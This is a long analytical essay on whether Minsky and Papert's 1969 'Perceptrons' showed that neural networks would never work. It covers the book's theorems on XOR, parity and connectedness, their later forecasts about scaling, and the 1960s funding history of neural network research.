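# The argument that experts once said neural networks would never work, citing Perceptrons

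## The argument and the people who make it

*Perceptrons* is a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the mathematician Seymour Papert. It examines what a simple kind of neural network can and cannot compute. Neural networks now underlie nearly every leading AI system, and people arguing about the future of AI often cite the book as the classic case of experts getting it wrong. They argue that experts once said neural networks would never work, so there is little reason to listen to the experts who doubt AI now.

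Whether the argument holds depends on what Minsky and Papert wrote and how their book affected neural network research. It also depends on whether one famous mistake, if it was a mistake, is evidence against doubters half a century later. These questions are easier to follow with some knowledge of how perceptrons worked.

### Perceptrons, multilayer networks and backpropagation

Frank Rosenblatt, a scientist at Cornell University, invented the perceptron, a machine that learns from examples to sort its inputs into two classes. The US Navy unveiled it in 1958 as a thinking machine. It was then a simulation on an IBM 704 computer, according to *The Perceptron*, a short history from the Indian Institute of Science. The hardware version, the Mark I, had components joined by wires and changed its connections after a wrong answer, according to The Conversation.

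A perceptron takes inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, for example the light and dark points of an image. Each input has a weight wᵢ, a number for how strongly it counts towards a yes or a no. The machine answers yes if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ,

where θ is the threshold. Training leaves the weights alone after a right answer. After a wrong no, it adds a small amount to the weight of every active input; after a wrong yes, it subtracts that amount. Suppose two inputs are active, with weights 0.2 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. The sum is 0.6, so the machine answers yes. If the right answer was no, a step of 0.1 brings the weights down to 0.1 and 0.3, the sum falls to 0.4, and next time the machine gets it right. (The full rule also moves the threshold.)

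Rosenblatt's procedure was guaranteed to find a set of weights that solved a problem if one existed. Geoffrey Hinton, who played a leading part in making neural networks work, said in a June 2024 interview with Vassilis Galanos on the history of AI at Edinburgh that sometimes no such set exists. The standard example is XOR, the problem of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is active. Rosenblatt put a layer of random connections in front of the adjustable ones, but Hinton thinks this made little difference to what the machine could do.

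A multilayer network has one or more layers of trainable units, called hidden units, between input and output. If these units only passed on their weighted sums, the extra layer would add nothing. Multiplying the inputs x by one table of weights A and the result by another table B gives B(Ax), which equals (BA)x, so a single layer with the weights BA would give the same output. Each hidden unit therefore also applies a nonlinear function to its sum, typically a smooth S-shaped curve, which lets the network represent problems that a single layer cannot. Training is harder than in a perceptron, where every adjustable weight directly affects the answer and it is obvious which way to change it. A hidden unit affects the answer only through other units, and the training examples do not include a correct value for it.

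Backpropagation gets round this with calculus. The network first processes an example, and the trainer measures the error E, say the squared difference between the output and the right answer. For each output unit k, one then works out δₖ, the rate at which E changes as that unit's weighted sum changes. A hidden unit j affects E through all the output units it feeds, so its own rate is

δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) × Σₖ wⱼₖδₖ,

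where zⱼ is the unit's weighted sum, f′(zⱼ) is the slope of its curve at that point, and wⱼₖ is the weight from unit j to unit k. The weight from input i to hidden unit j changes the error at the rate xᵢδⱼ, and training moves that weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. In a deeper network the calculation repeats, layer by layer, back to the input. There is no guarantee of finding the best weights, and Hinton recalls that for many years people assumed the method would get stuck on poor ones, without checking whether it did.

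Several groups invented backpropagation separately, and it came into wide use in the mid-1980s. Hinton described one early demonstration, which he regards as a tiny language model, to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning*. The data were family trees, split into triples of a person, a relationship and a second person, and the network had to predict the second person from the other two terms. There were 112 triples, 104 for training and eight for testing. The network learned to represent each person by six numbers, which turned out to stand for features such as nationality, generation and branch of the family. Nobody had put those features in by hand.

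Work of this kind belongs to connectionism, which builds intelligence from networks of simple trainable units. Its rival, symbolic AI, uses explicit symbols and rules. Programmers wrote "if-then" instructions one by one, and for years such methods seemed likely to win, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s did not draw on statistics or probability, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a history column in Communications of the ACM.

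The two camps disagreed about what intelligence is. Symbolic researchers admired Terry Winograd's thesis on language and believed that a program understood English if it could follow an instruction about coloured blocks and move the right one in a simulation. They also told Hinton that neural networks were hopeless because they couldn't do recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. He built a network that could, and gave a talk about it in 1973. His colleagues wondered why anyone would bother, since an ordinary computer did recursion easily.

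### The standard story and the Perceptrons argument

In the standard story, Rosenblatt's perceptron raised enormous hopes, but in 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that neural networks could not compute even trivial functions such as XOR. Researchers and funders believed them, and all but a few stubborn people stopped working on neural networks. In the 1980s those few used backpropagation to train networks with more layers, and in 2012 their networks beat the best image-recognition systems. Today's chatbots are the result. On this account, the experts were wrong and delayed the field by decades.

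People tell the story with varying degrees of care. IISc names scientific rivalry as a key reason it took nearly half a century to get from the perceptron to the full power of AI. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a university course chapter, says the wider AI community misinterpreted a correct result and almost completely abandoned neural networks for over a decade. In *One AI or Many?*, on The Daily Papert, Papert retells the story as a fairy tale in which neural networks are Snow White. He and Minsky show the world a heart as proof that she is dead, but it came from a pig, which represents the one-layer perceptron. In this version, *Perceptrons* exposed serious limits in one class of network, and people thought it ruled out all neural networks.

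The Perceptrons argument adds a lesson for the present:

1. Leading experts said that neural networks would never work.
2. The field believed them and stopped.
3. Neural networks then succeeded.
4. So expert pessimism about AI today deserves little weight.

Nobody now disputes step 3. Step 2 matters less to the conclusion than it seems to, because a wrong prediction is wrong whether or not anyone acts on it. Step 2 adds that the prediction did damage, which supports a separate lesson about letting doubters decide what gets funded. The conclusion depends mostly on step 1 and on an unstated premise that today's doubters share whatever led the doubters of 1969 into error.

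### Who makes the argument, and how much of it

The complete argument is surprisingly hard to find in print, but well-known writers use parts of it, often for their own purposes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, came close to the standard story in 2008 when he wrote that Minsky and Papert's point about XOR "killed off research in neural networks for the next ten years". But he accepts their proof and does not accuse them of a bad forecast. He was struck by how long backpropagation took to follow the perceptron. It looks so simple in hindsight that, without knowing the history, he would have guessed three days at most. It took 17 years, from 1957 to 1974. He argues that if even obvious mathematics takes that long, a theory of how to make advanced AI safe could take decades, and that it is foolish to say the theory can wait because AI is 30 years away.

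But slow mathematics should also slow down the building of AI, which supports the person who says 30 years. Yudkowsky can accept that, because he only needs the safety theory to be slow too. The dates also don't quite fit the claim of ten years of dead research. He counts from Rosenblatt's machine, and only five years passed between *Perceptrons* and 1974.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern judges experts much more harshly in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Gwern was responding to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion adjustable weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor. It kept improving with size, though many people, including Gwern, had expected the gains to tail off. The scaling hypothesis holds that intelligence comes mostly from simple units and simple learning methods at a large enough scale. Gwern complains that AI researchers have no coherent model of how progress happens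 and do not learn from failed predictions. Gwern calls their comments on AI risk "meaningless" because the researchers would say the same things in public whether or not the hypothesis were true.

That last claim has an exact form in probability theory. Write H for the scaling hypothesis and S for an expert's statement of doubt. Then

odds of H after hearing S = odds of H before × P(S if H is true) / P(S if H is false).

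If the experts would say S either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. So even someone who agrees with Gwern completely should ignore the doubters rather than believe the opposite of what they say. Gwern expects more progress for a separate reason, which is that performance had improved smoothly with size. Gwern criticizes today's researchers on the evidence of GPT-3 and does not rely on Minsky and Papert's book.

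I find the charge too sweeping, a reader of Hinton's interviews might say, and there is some evidence for that reader.

Some experts did change their public statements with the evidence. In 2012 two of Hinton's students entered a neural network in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15 or 16 percent, while the best rival systems had levelled off at around 25. Hinton told Mitchell that his most vigorous opponents, Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman, conceded after seeing the results. Zisserman then took up neural networks, and within about a year his group was building better ones.

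Yuxi Liu's Berkeley lecture *Neural networks, 1900 – 1990* (2024) uses the familiar periods, with a "Winter" in the 1960s and 1970s and a spring in the 1980s. But Liu's long essay on the perceptron controversy, written as a companion to Gwern's, argues that connectionism died because researchers had no technical means of scaling up their networks, and revived when backpropagation gave them one. This account no longer blames the book, so step 2 is dropped. It still presents Minsky and Papert as having opposed scaling for decades, so step 1 changes from "neural networks will never work" to "making them bigger will not help". The new version is closer to what people argue about now, but it is still a thesis about Minsky and Papert, and applying it to anyone's forecast today takes a further step.

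Hinton is the best witness to the dismissal. He arrived in Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972, just as his supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, was giving up neural networks for symbolic AI. Hinton kept promising to switch too if he couldn't get his networks working in another six months. He told Galanos that nearly everyone around him said Minsky and Papert had proved neural networks to be nonsense. Hinton says they "never proved it was nonsense". *Perceptrons* showed what networks with one layer of adjustable weights could not do and left open what deeper ones could do, though Hinton thinks Minsky and Papert "sort of implied" that nobody would find a learning method for deeper networks. As he remembers it, the unqualified "never" in step 1 came from the book's readers.

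Hinton gave these recollections half a century later, after his side had won. He also admits his own misjudgements. In the 1980s he withdrew as an author of the connectionists' main handbook because he thought backpropagation was "a silly idea" and that a rival method, the Boltzmann machine, was the future. Since leaving Google in 2023 he has warned that AI threatens human existence, and he connects the people who call this science fiction with old-fashioned symbolic AI. But the reason he gave Mitchell for the warning is that neural networks are a better form of intelligence than ours, because copies of the same network can share what they learn. He doesn't base the warning on his critics' record.

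Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, does rest much of his argument on the critics' record. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, quotes his view that sceptics keep naming things deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) will not do and keep being "quickly proven wrong". He concludes that "you should never bet against deep learning", and finds it strikingly plausible that by 2027 models will do the work of an AI researcher. This is step 4 in a strong form. His argument is better in one respect because it draws on the past decade of AI rather than 1969, and a run of failed predictions is stronger evidence than a single anecdote. How much stronger depends on how often sceptics were right in the same years, which a list of their failures leaves out.

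Two essays from 2026 treat the history differently. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* replies to people who say that language models will never reach human-level AI, that a new paradigm is necessary, and that the danger is therefore remote. He names Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus as sceptics of this kind, and for the sake of argument he accepts that a new paradigm is needed. He then estimates how long it would take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for something grows with the time already passed. His figures fit a formula in which, if *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). This gives an even chance of another breakthrough within *a* years and a 25 percent chance within *a*/3 years. The transformer, the design behind current language models, is nine years old, so there is an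 even chance of something as big within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the figures are 16 years and about five.

The rule is crude, and its answer depends on which breakthroughs one chooses. A discovery as big as the transformer might also be the wrong discovery. But the argument doesn't depend on any expert having been wrong, so it withstands objections that would defeat the Perceptrons argument.

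In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, published in November 2026, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that technologies fail until decades of effort make them work, and that they later reach their limits. The first point suits admirers of neural networks. As an example of the second, steam power transformed the world for about two hundred years but turned out to be the wrong technology for aeroplanes and rockets. Brooks grants that neural networks have had repeated success, and says nobody knows how far they can go. He thinks it sensible to work on their successors now. If the eventual success of long-doubted work is a reason to support today's leading method, it is also a reason to support the unfashionable alternatives.

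### Two conclusions

Aschenbrenner and Alexander both tell readers not to be reassured by sceptics, but they draw different conclusions. Aschenbrenner forecasts that advanced AI is more likely, or nearer, than the sceptics say. Alexander, like Yudkowsky in 2008, argues that expert doubt is no reason to delay precautions.

Anyone who uses this argument to forecast an earlier date has to show that experts lean towards pessimism, and by roughly how much. Showing that experts are unreliable isn't enough, because unreliable people can be too optimistic as often as they are too pessimistic.

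The conclusion about risk can rest on a weaker claim, that experts are too sure of their forecasts. If experts expect advanced AI in 40 years, with a standard deviation of eight years on a bell-shaped curve, the chance of its arriving within 24 years is about 2 percent. Doubling the standard deviation to 16 years to correct for overconfidence leaves the central forecast at 40 years but raises the chance of arrival within 24 to about 16 percent. A person could therefore accept the experts' central forecast and still think it reckless to wait. Whether the higher chance justifies a given precaution depends on what the precaution costs, how long it takes to prepare and how much harm it would prevent.

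## What the book proved and what it predicted

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved theorems that hold for every machine that fits their definitions. They also guessed about machines the theorems didn't cover, and only those guesses could turn out wrong. People who cite the book to show that leading experts said neural networks would never work usually quote the XOR theorem as if it were a forecast.

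### XOR

A perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, answers yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. To compute XOR it has to get four cases right:

- Neither input is active and the answer is no, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Only the first is active and the answer is yes, so w₁ > θ.
- Only the second is active and the answer is yes, so w₂ > θ.
- Both are active and the answer is no, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights meet all the conditions, so training can't find any that do.

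A second layer solves the problem. One hidden unit computes OR (x₁ + x₂ > 0.5), and another computes NAND, meaning "not both" (−x₁ − x₂ > −1.5). The output unit computes AND, so it fires only when both hidden units do. That happens when exactly one input is active, because OR stays off when neither is active and NAND stays off when both are.

*A Revisionist History of Connectionism* (Berkeley, 1997) recounts that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of simple on-off units, given unlimited memory, could compute anything a computer can. Researchers had long known this by 1969, but they lacked a method for training such networks.

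The machines in the book can compute XOR. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) defines a perceptron as a device that first computes many simple yes-or-no features of its input and then takes a weighted vote of them. Training adjusts only the weights in the vote. If one of the features is "both inputs are active", which equals x₁x₂, then the test x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ > 0 computes XOR. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) had already given the corresponding formula for the opposite property, that the two inputs agree. Minsky and Papert wanted to know how much of the input a single feature has to cover.

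### Order and parity

*Perceptrons* classifies properties by their order. A property's order is the smallest number k for which a weighted vote can compute the property using features that each depend on at most k input points. OR has order 1 and XOR has order 2. The theory needs some limit of this kind because otherwise one feature could compute the property itself, and the vote would just pass on the result.

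Order is hard to guess. The question of whether a picture has exactly M black points has order 2, however large the picture is. If the picture has s black points, the test 1 − (s − M)² > 0 succeeds only when s = M, and computing s² requires only counting pairs of black points. Convexity has order at most 3, because a figure that isn't convex has a point outside it that lies between two points inside it, and a feature that depends on three points can detect that.

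The order of parity is n, the number of points in the whole picture, even though parity looks no harder than counting to M. The proof (Theorem 3.1.1 in the book) starts from a perceptron that computes parity with features of at most k points.

1. *Replace the features with masks.* A mask is a feature that equals 1 when every point in some set is black. Any feature of k points is a weighted sum of masks on those points. For example, "x₁ but not x₂" equals x₁ − x₁x₂. So the perceptron might as well use masks of at most k points.
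2. *Average over all permutations of the points.* Rearranging the points never changes whether the number of black ones is odd. A set of weights that works therefore still works after any rearrangement, and so does the average over all the rearrangements. In the averaged perceptron, all masks of the same size have the same weight.
3. *Turn the sum into a polynomial.* With s black points, the number of masks of size j that equal 1 is s(s − 1)…(s − j + 1)/j!, a polynomial in s of degree j. The whole weighted sum minus the threshold is then a polynomial P(s) of degree at most k.
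4. *Count the sign changes.* P(s) has to be negative at s = 0, positive at 1, negative at 2, and so on up to n. (A small change to the threshold removes any exact zeros.) That makes n changes of sign, and a polynomial of degree k has at most k. So k is at least n.

For two points, the parity result is the XOR result again, since a straight line cannot go from negative to positive and back. To compute parity for a picture of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron needs at least one feature that depends on all 10,000.

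A multilayer network can meet that requirement with fairly few units. Hidden unit j fires when at least j points are black, and the output unit weights the hidden units +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. With s black points, the first s hidden units fire, and their weighted sum is 1 if s is odd and 0 if it is even. The network thus computes parity on n points with n hidden units, each connected to every point. Minsky and Papert had this formula in 1967, as a way to build any function of the number of black points from simple threshold tests.

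The same paper gives an even better example of the benefit of a second layer. It involves three separate regions of a picture, A, B and C. "A has more black points than C" has order 1, and so does "B has more black points than C". But the order of the statement that both are true can be arbitrarily high if the regions are large enough. A network with a hidden layer needs only one hidden unit for each comparison and an output unit that computes AND.

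### Connectedness and local vision

Connectedness mattered more to Minsky and Papert than XOR did. They wrote in 1967 that most of their analysis seemed necessary just to prove that connectedness has no finite order. This means that, for any limit on the size of the features, a perceptron can't compute connectedness once the picture is large enough. On a 100 by 100 grid with opposite edges joined, they found that the features would have to look at many hundreds of points each.

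The book's introduction has a simpler proof for perceptrons whose features each cover one small patch. It uses figures made of three long parallel bars, with a short link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. The figure is in one piece if the two links go to different bars, but if they go to the same bar, the remaining bar is separate. The bars are so long that no patch covers both ends.

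The two ends of the drawing act like the two inputs in XOR. With both links at the top, the figure is in two pieces, so the evidence E must not exceed θ. Moving only the left link down connects the figure, so it must add enough evidence, L, to make E + L > θ. Moving only the right link down also connects it, so it must add enough, R, to make E + R > θ. Both L and R are therefore positive. When both links move down, the patches on each side change exactly as they did before, so the total is E + L + R. This also exceeds θ, so the perceptron classifies the figure as connected when it is again in two pieces.

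*Perceptrons* was mainly about when many small, independent observations can settle a question about a whole, and what resources that takes. *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1972) describes a case where they can. If the objects in a picture have no holes, one can count them by adding up how far their boundaries turn at each point, because every object contributes 360 degrees. But checking that there are no holes means checking that the background is connected, and connectedness was the original problem.

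H. D. Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, complained in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had studied "a severely limited class of machines" from a viewpoint alien to Rosenblatt's, and he called their title "seriously misleading". He had a point about the title. Rosenblatt used "perceptron" for a much wider family of machines, and had proved that a perceptron with no limit on its number of random units could learn any classification. Minsky and Papert answered that no one can build an unlimited machine. A picture of just 20 by 20 points has about 10¹²⁰ possible states, so a guarantee that may require a unit for each of them isn't much use. Still, the theorems are about the limited class, and a reader who took them as covering neural networks in general was misreading them.

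### What they expected of larger networks

Part of the 1969 book concerns scale. Minsky and Papert wrote that the perceptron projects of the 1960s had generally been disappointing. They said the machines could handle very simple problems but got rapidly worse on harder ones, and that making them bigger or running them longer usually didn't help much. They saw no good coming from experiments that ignored limits which "will assert themselves as soon as the small model is scaled up". They supported this with calculations. For some properties, the largest weight is so much larger than the smallest that no simple analogue device could store the weights for a picture of more than about 20 points. For others, the training time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture.

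They also insisted that they had nothing against machines that learn, but they thought that learning anything significant at a reasonable speed required a good deal of initial structure. They thought the "solemn experts" who complained about exaggerated claims in early cybernetics had been more wrong than the enthusiasts.

The sentence that comes closest to "never" is near the end of the book, where Minsky and Papert judged the extension of perceptrons to more layers to be "sterile" (Berkeley locates it on pages 231–232). They called this an intuitive judgement and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. They added that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for multilayer machines. It was a bad guess, and they were also wrong about what might overturn it, since backpropagation works without a convergence theorem.

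Minsky and Papert were blunter two years later, in the 1971 progress report of Project MAC, MIT's computing programme. Their part of the report, which they reissued as a laboratory memo in January 1972, describes the "Gamba perceptron", in which threshold units feed into another threshold unit, as in a network with one hidden layer. Harvey Cohen, who worked at the laboratory from 1974, quotes their assessment from the 1971 report. They wrote that "virtually nothing is known" about what such a machine can compute, but that they believed it "can do little more than can a low order perceptron".

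Taken literally, that was false when they wrote it. A Gamba perceptron with n hidden units can compute parity on n points, which no perceptron of low order can do, and they had published the formula in their own 1967 paper. They may have meant the more defensible opinion that such machines would be of little practical use at a realistic size, but they didn't say so.

By 1988 connectionism had revived, and Minsky and Papert reissued the book with a new prologue and epilogue. They maintained that little of significance had changed since 1969. They thought gradient descent, the method of small downhill steps that backpropagation makes possible, would fail on large problems because it would settle into poor solutions, need enormous weights and take too long. They expected intelligence to require many specialised methods working together, and doubted that one uniform network could achieve it.

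Papert put the case more informally the same year, in the essay on The Daily Papert. His example was a multilayer network that took 2,232 training steps to learn XOR, with each step using one of the four possible inputs. He suggested that all of recent connectionism might rest "on quicksand", because all its demonstrations were toy problems and no theory showed that the performance would hold up on problems of realistic size.

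In the same essay, Papert conceded that the 1969 book had demonstrated "something much less" than the death of neural networks. He said more than half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons can do. He softened his position on what the theorems meant but stood by the forecast.

It was reasonable in 1988 to worry that the networks would not scale. Nobody could prove that they would, and small demonstrations are poor evidence about large systems. Papert recommended assuming that a new kind of network had the old faults until someone showed otherwise. That is a sensible rule for deciding what has been established, but it doesn't justify the epilogue's prediction that the networks would fail.

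### How many layers does connectedness need?

In 2008 someone posting under Minsky's name commented on Yudkowsky's post about neural networks, accusing him of repeating misinformation from people who hadn't read *Perceptrons*. The commenter claimed that even a multilayer network cannot tell whether a picture contains one object or several unless the network has about as many layers as the picture has points. The commenter said this was because a network without loops cannot do the necessary recursion, but admitted to having no decent proof.

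Whether or not Minsky wrote the comment, he held a similar view. In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in January 2011, he said that a machine needs internal loops to count the objects in a picture. He complained that neural network researchers believed a "false rumor" that a different training method had overcome the problem.

The comment's figure of something like 10,000 layers is far too high for a picture of 10,000 points. About 30 are enough, because a network can use repeated doubling to compute which points are connected. It first computes which pairs of black points are neighbours. Two points are within two steps of each other if some third point is within one step of both, and within four steps if some third point is within two steps of both. Each doubling takes two layers, one of AND units to test every possible third point and one of OR units to combine the results.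 No path in the picture needs more than 9,999 steps, and 14 doublings cover 16,384. Those doublings take 28 layers, and the first and last steps add a few more. The layers would be very wide, with up to a trillion units each, but that number grows only as the cube of the number of points.

The comment was nearer the mark in holding that depth has to grow with the problem. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, studied transformers whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. They proved that such transformers can solve graph connectivity, the general form of the problem. Transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot, if some widely believed conjectures about computational complexity are true. So there probably is a limit of the kind Minsky had in mind, but it is a very mild one: doubling the length of the input adds only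 a constant number of layers. (These results show that suitable weights exist. Whether training finds them is a separate question.)

Loops also help, as Minsky thought. A chatbot that writes out its reasoning reads each word back in before producing the next, so it can carry out many more sequential steps than it has layers.

### How the forecasts turned out

The book's theorems remain true despite the success of deep learning. A low-order perceptron still can't compute parity on a large picture, but modern networks aren't low-order perceptrons, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

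The prediction about scaling failed. It covered reasoning as well as vision. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, called purely numerical networks "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well". In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A month earlier, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 of the final answers right. Both models are large neural networks trained by gradient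 descent.

Minsky's defenders can find some support in the Riemann proof. In 1990 Minsky wanted systems that combined networks with symbols, and he thought symbolic systems alone were deficient too. The proof is written in Lean, a formal language in which a conventional program checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But the checker only verifies an existing proof, and a network did much of the work of finding this one.

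Step 1 therefore needs rewording. Minsky and Papert never proved, or claimed to have proved, that neural networks could not work. They guessed in 1969 that adding layers would be fruitless, and by 1988 they were arguing, wrongly, that networks trained by gradient descent would fail at realistic sizes.

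## Whether the book ended neural network research

Step 2 of the Perceptrons argument is that researchers believed Minsky and Papert and stopped working on neural networks. Textbooks teach something close to this. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard undergraduate text since 1995, says that the theorems did not cover multilayer networks, but that research funding "soon dwindled to almost nothing". Minsky went further in a 1981 magazine profile, quoted by Olazaran (1991) in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, saying that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". Triple Ampersand (2020) reports a stronger version, that the book led to an "AI winter", a decade and a half without AI research.

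AI as a whole grew fast in the decade after *Perceptrons*, so if any research stopped, it was in only one branch of the field. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh gives membership figures for SIGART, the main American interest group for AI, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978.

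### Olazaran's account

The fullest study of that branch is still Mikel Olazaran's doctoral thesis at Edinburgh. He interviewed 42 people, nearly all of them in 1989, and corresponded with four more. They included Minsky, Papert, several builders of the 1960s machines and two officials who had worked on research funding at the Office of Naval Research. Rosenblatt and Block had died, so their views come from their publications and their colleagues' memories.

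Olazaran borrows a theory from the sociology of science, which holds that evidence can always be interpreted in more than one way. On this theory, a scientific controversy closes when one side has gathered so many allies, including money and machines as well as people, that the other side can no longer answer it. Afterwards, the winning side's interpretation seems to have been the only one.

Both sides agreed that a single layer had severe limits. Minsky and Papert saw these as a reason to doubt the whole approach, while Rosenblatt's circle saw them as a reason to study networks with more layers. Olazaran argues in a 1996 article that Minsky and Papert's reading became official because it helped to legitimize symbolic AI, which by then had its own system of funding and authority. He cites, for example, a 1976 paper in which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted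 the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. Their colleagues had helped to produce that absence in 1963, when the editors of *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers, left out neural networks on the ground that their progress was "barely discernible".

Olazaran's theory gives too little weight to the machines' performance. He holds that a side's technical superiority is a result of winning the controversy and so cannot explain why it won. But his own interviewees repeatedly describe a technical problem that the losing side had and nobody could solve. One can accept his evidence about who left, and when, without accepting this part of his theory.

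### Who left before 1969

The dates, most of them from the thesis, are awkward for the standard story.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1961 | Minsky publishes objections to perceptrons. In the same journal volume, a review by J. K. Hawkins explains the XOR problem and notes that nobody knows how to train the extra layers that would solve it. |
| 1963 | Papert arrives at MIT, and he and Minsky begin the project that becomes *Perceptrons*. |
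| 1965–1967 | Two of the three main American neural network groups move to other work. |
| 1969 | *Perceptrons* appears. |
| 1971 | Rosenblatt dies in a boating accident on his 43rd birthday. |
| 1974 | Paul Werbos describes a form of backpropagation in a Harvard thesis. |
| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publish the version that catches on. |

The researchers the book criticized already knew about most of the problems it described. In 1962 Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen open problems with perceptrons, including how to train the earlier layers and how to separate a figure from its background. The second problem is close to Minsky and Papert's connectedness problem.

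Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had built the Madaline, which had up to 1,000 adjustable weights in its first layer and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, in its second. The group wanted both layers to learn. In 1962 Widrow described a procedure that adjusted as few first-layer units as possible, and changed the second layer only if that failed. The procedure worked on a network of three units feeding a fourth, but the group never found a general rule. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and that this, if anything, was why he stopped.

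Widrow also had a more promising use for his group's work, in signal processing. The rule the group had invented for training a single layer was very good at cleaning up signals. It could make an antenna reject a jammer's signal, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used it to correct distortion on telephone lines. Widrow linked the move away from neural networks to his colleague Marcian Hoff's departure for Intel in "about 1965 or 1966". That date can't be quite right, because Intel was founded in 1968, but the group published its work on antennas in 1967, so the move did come before *Perceptrons*. When Widrow read the book, he thought it was good mathematics but largely irrelevant, since his own networks were much more complicated than the ones in it. They were more complicated, but he had not been able to train those networks.

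The second group, under Charles Rosen at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), built Minos, the largest machine of the period, with 6,600 adjustable weights made from magnetic cores. In one test it had to sort 75 images of military map symbols into 15 categories. After 75 passes through these training images, it was still making about five errors per pass. A projector fault then ended the test. Nils Nilsson, the group's main theorist, wrote in 1965 that no efficient procedure was known for training both layers of a network together. The group's Army contract ended in January 1966. Rosen remembered that money was running out and that each small improvement was harder to get than the last.

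The SRI researchers then hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, who taught them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. They later built Shakey, a well-known mobile robot that planned its actions with symbols.

These dates show that the book didn't drive the two groups out, but Minsky and Papert may still have contributed. Minsky had been arguing with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, and he had been a consultant to SRI. Rosen complained that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business", and Olazaran thinks Minsky probably influenced the group's change of direction. The early researchers he interviewed agreed that Minsky and Papert's arguments were having an effect by the mid-1960s. Still, replacing the book with a decade of hostile talk doesn't rescue step 2, because Nilsson complained about training at the time, and his complaint doesn't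 depend on Minsky's criticism. Widrow gave the same reason. Criticism probably made it easier to leave, but the researchers already had a reason to, because their machines weren't getting better.

### Rosenblatt's money

Rosenblatt carried on, and in his last years he was working on a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak. It was called Tobermory, after a talking cat in a short story by Saki, and its hardware filled a large room at Cornell. He lacked the money to build on the scale he wanted, for reasons that also go back to before 1969.

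Frank Rosenblatt's main sponsor was the Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there, said its typical grant in the 1960s was $40,000 or $50,000. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, and it supplied about three quarters of American funding for AI in the decade from 1964. Most of ARPA's AI money went to MIT and Stanford, according to Communications of the ACM. The favoured laboratories also got the computers, while the SRI group had no digital computer on which to simulate its networks until June 1964, four years into the project.

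Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums "well before" Perceptrons came out. Denicoff thought the work promised too little practical return. Marshall Yovits, who had approved the Navy's early support, said that a large perceptron would have been pointless with the components of the time. Yovits also recalled that Rosenblatt never got a security clearance, because of his involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War, though the Navy managed to work with him.

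The Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 also hurt neural network research, at almost the same time as the book. It required Pentagon-funded research to have a direct military use. Richard O'Brien, head of biology at Cornell, said at a memorial in July 1971 that Rosenblatt had once had hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and that the amendment made the money disappear. That is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's figures, unless several agencies were paying for Rosenblatt's other projects, which included experiments on memory in rats. Anyone who blames *Perceptrons* for the loss of neural network funding around 1970 has to separate the book's effect from the law's. The law can't be the whole explanation either, because symbolic AI also depended on Pentagon money and remained dominant.

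Minsky and Papert did want to affect funding. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", and that he and Papert set out at that point to determine what such machines could do. Papert acknowledged the same motive in 1988. But by Denicoff's account, Rosenblatt wasn't getting the grants they were trying to stop.

### What happened after publication

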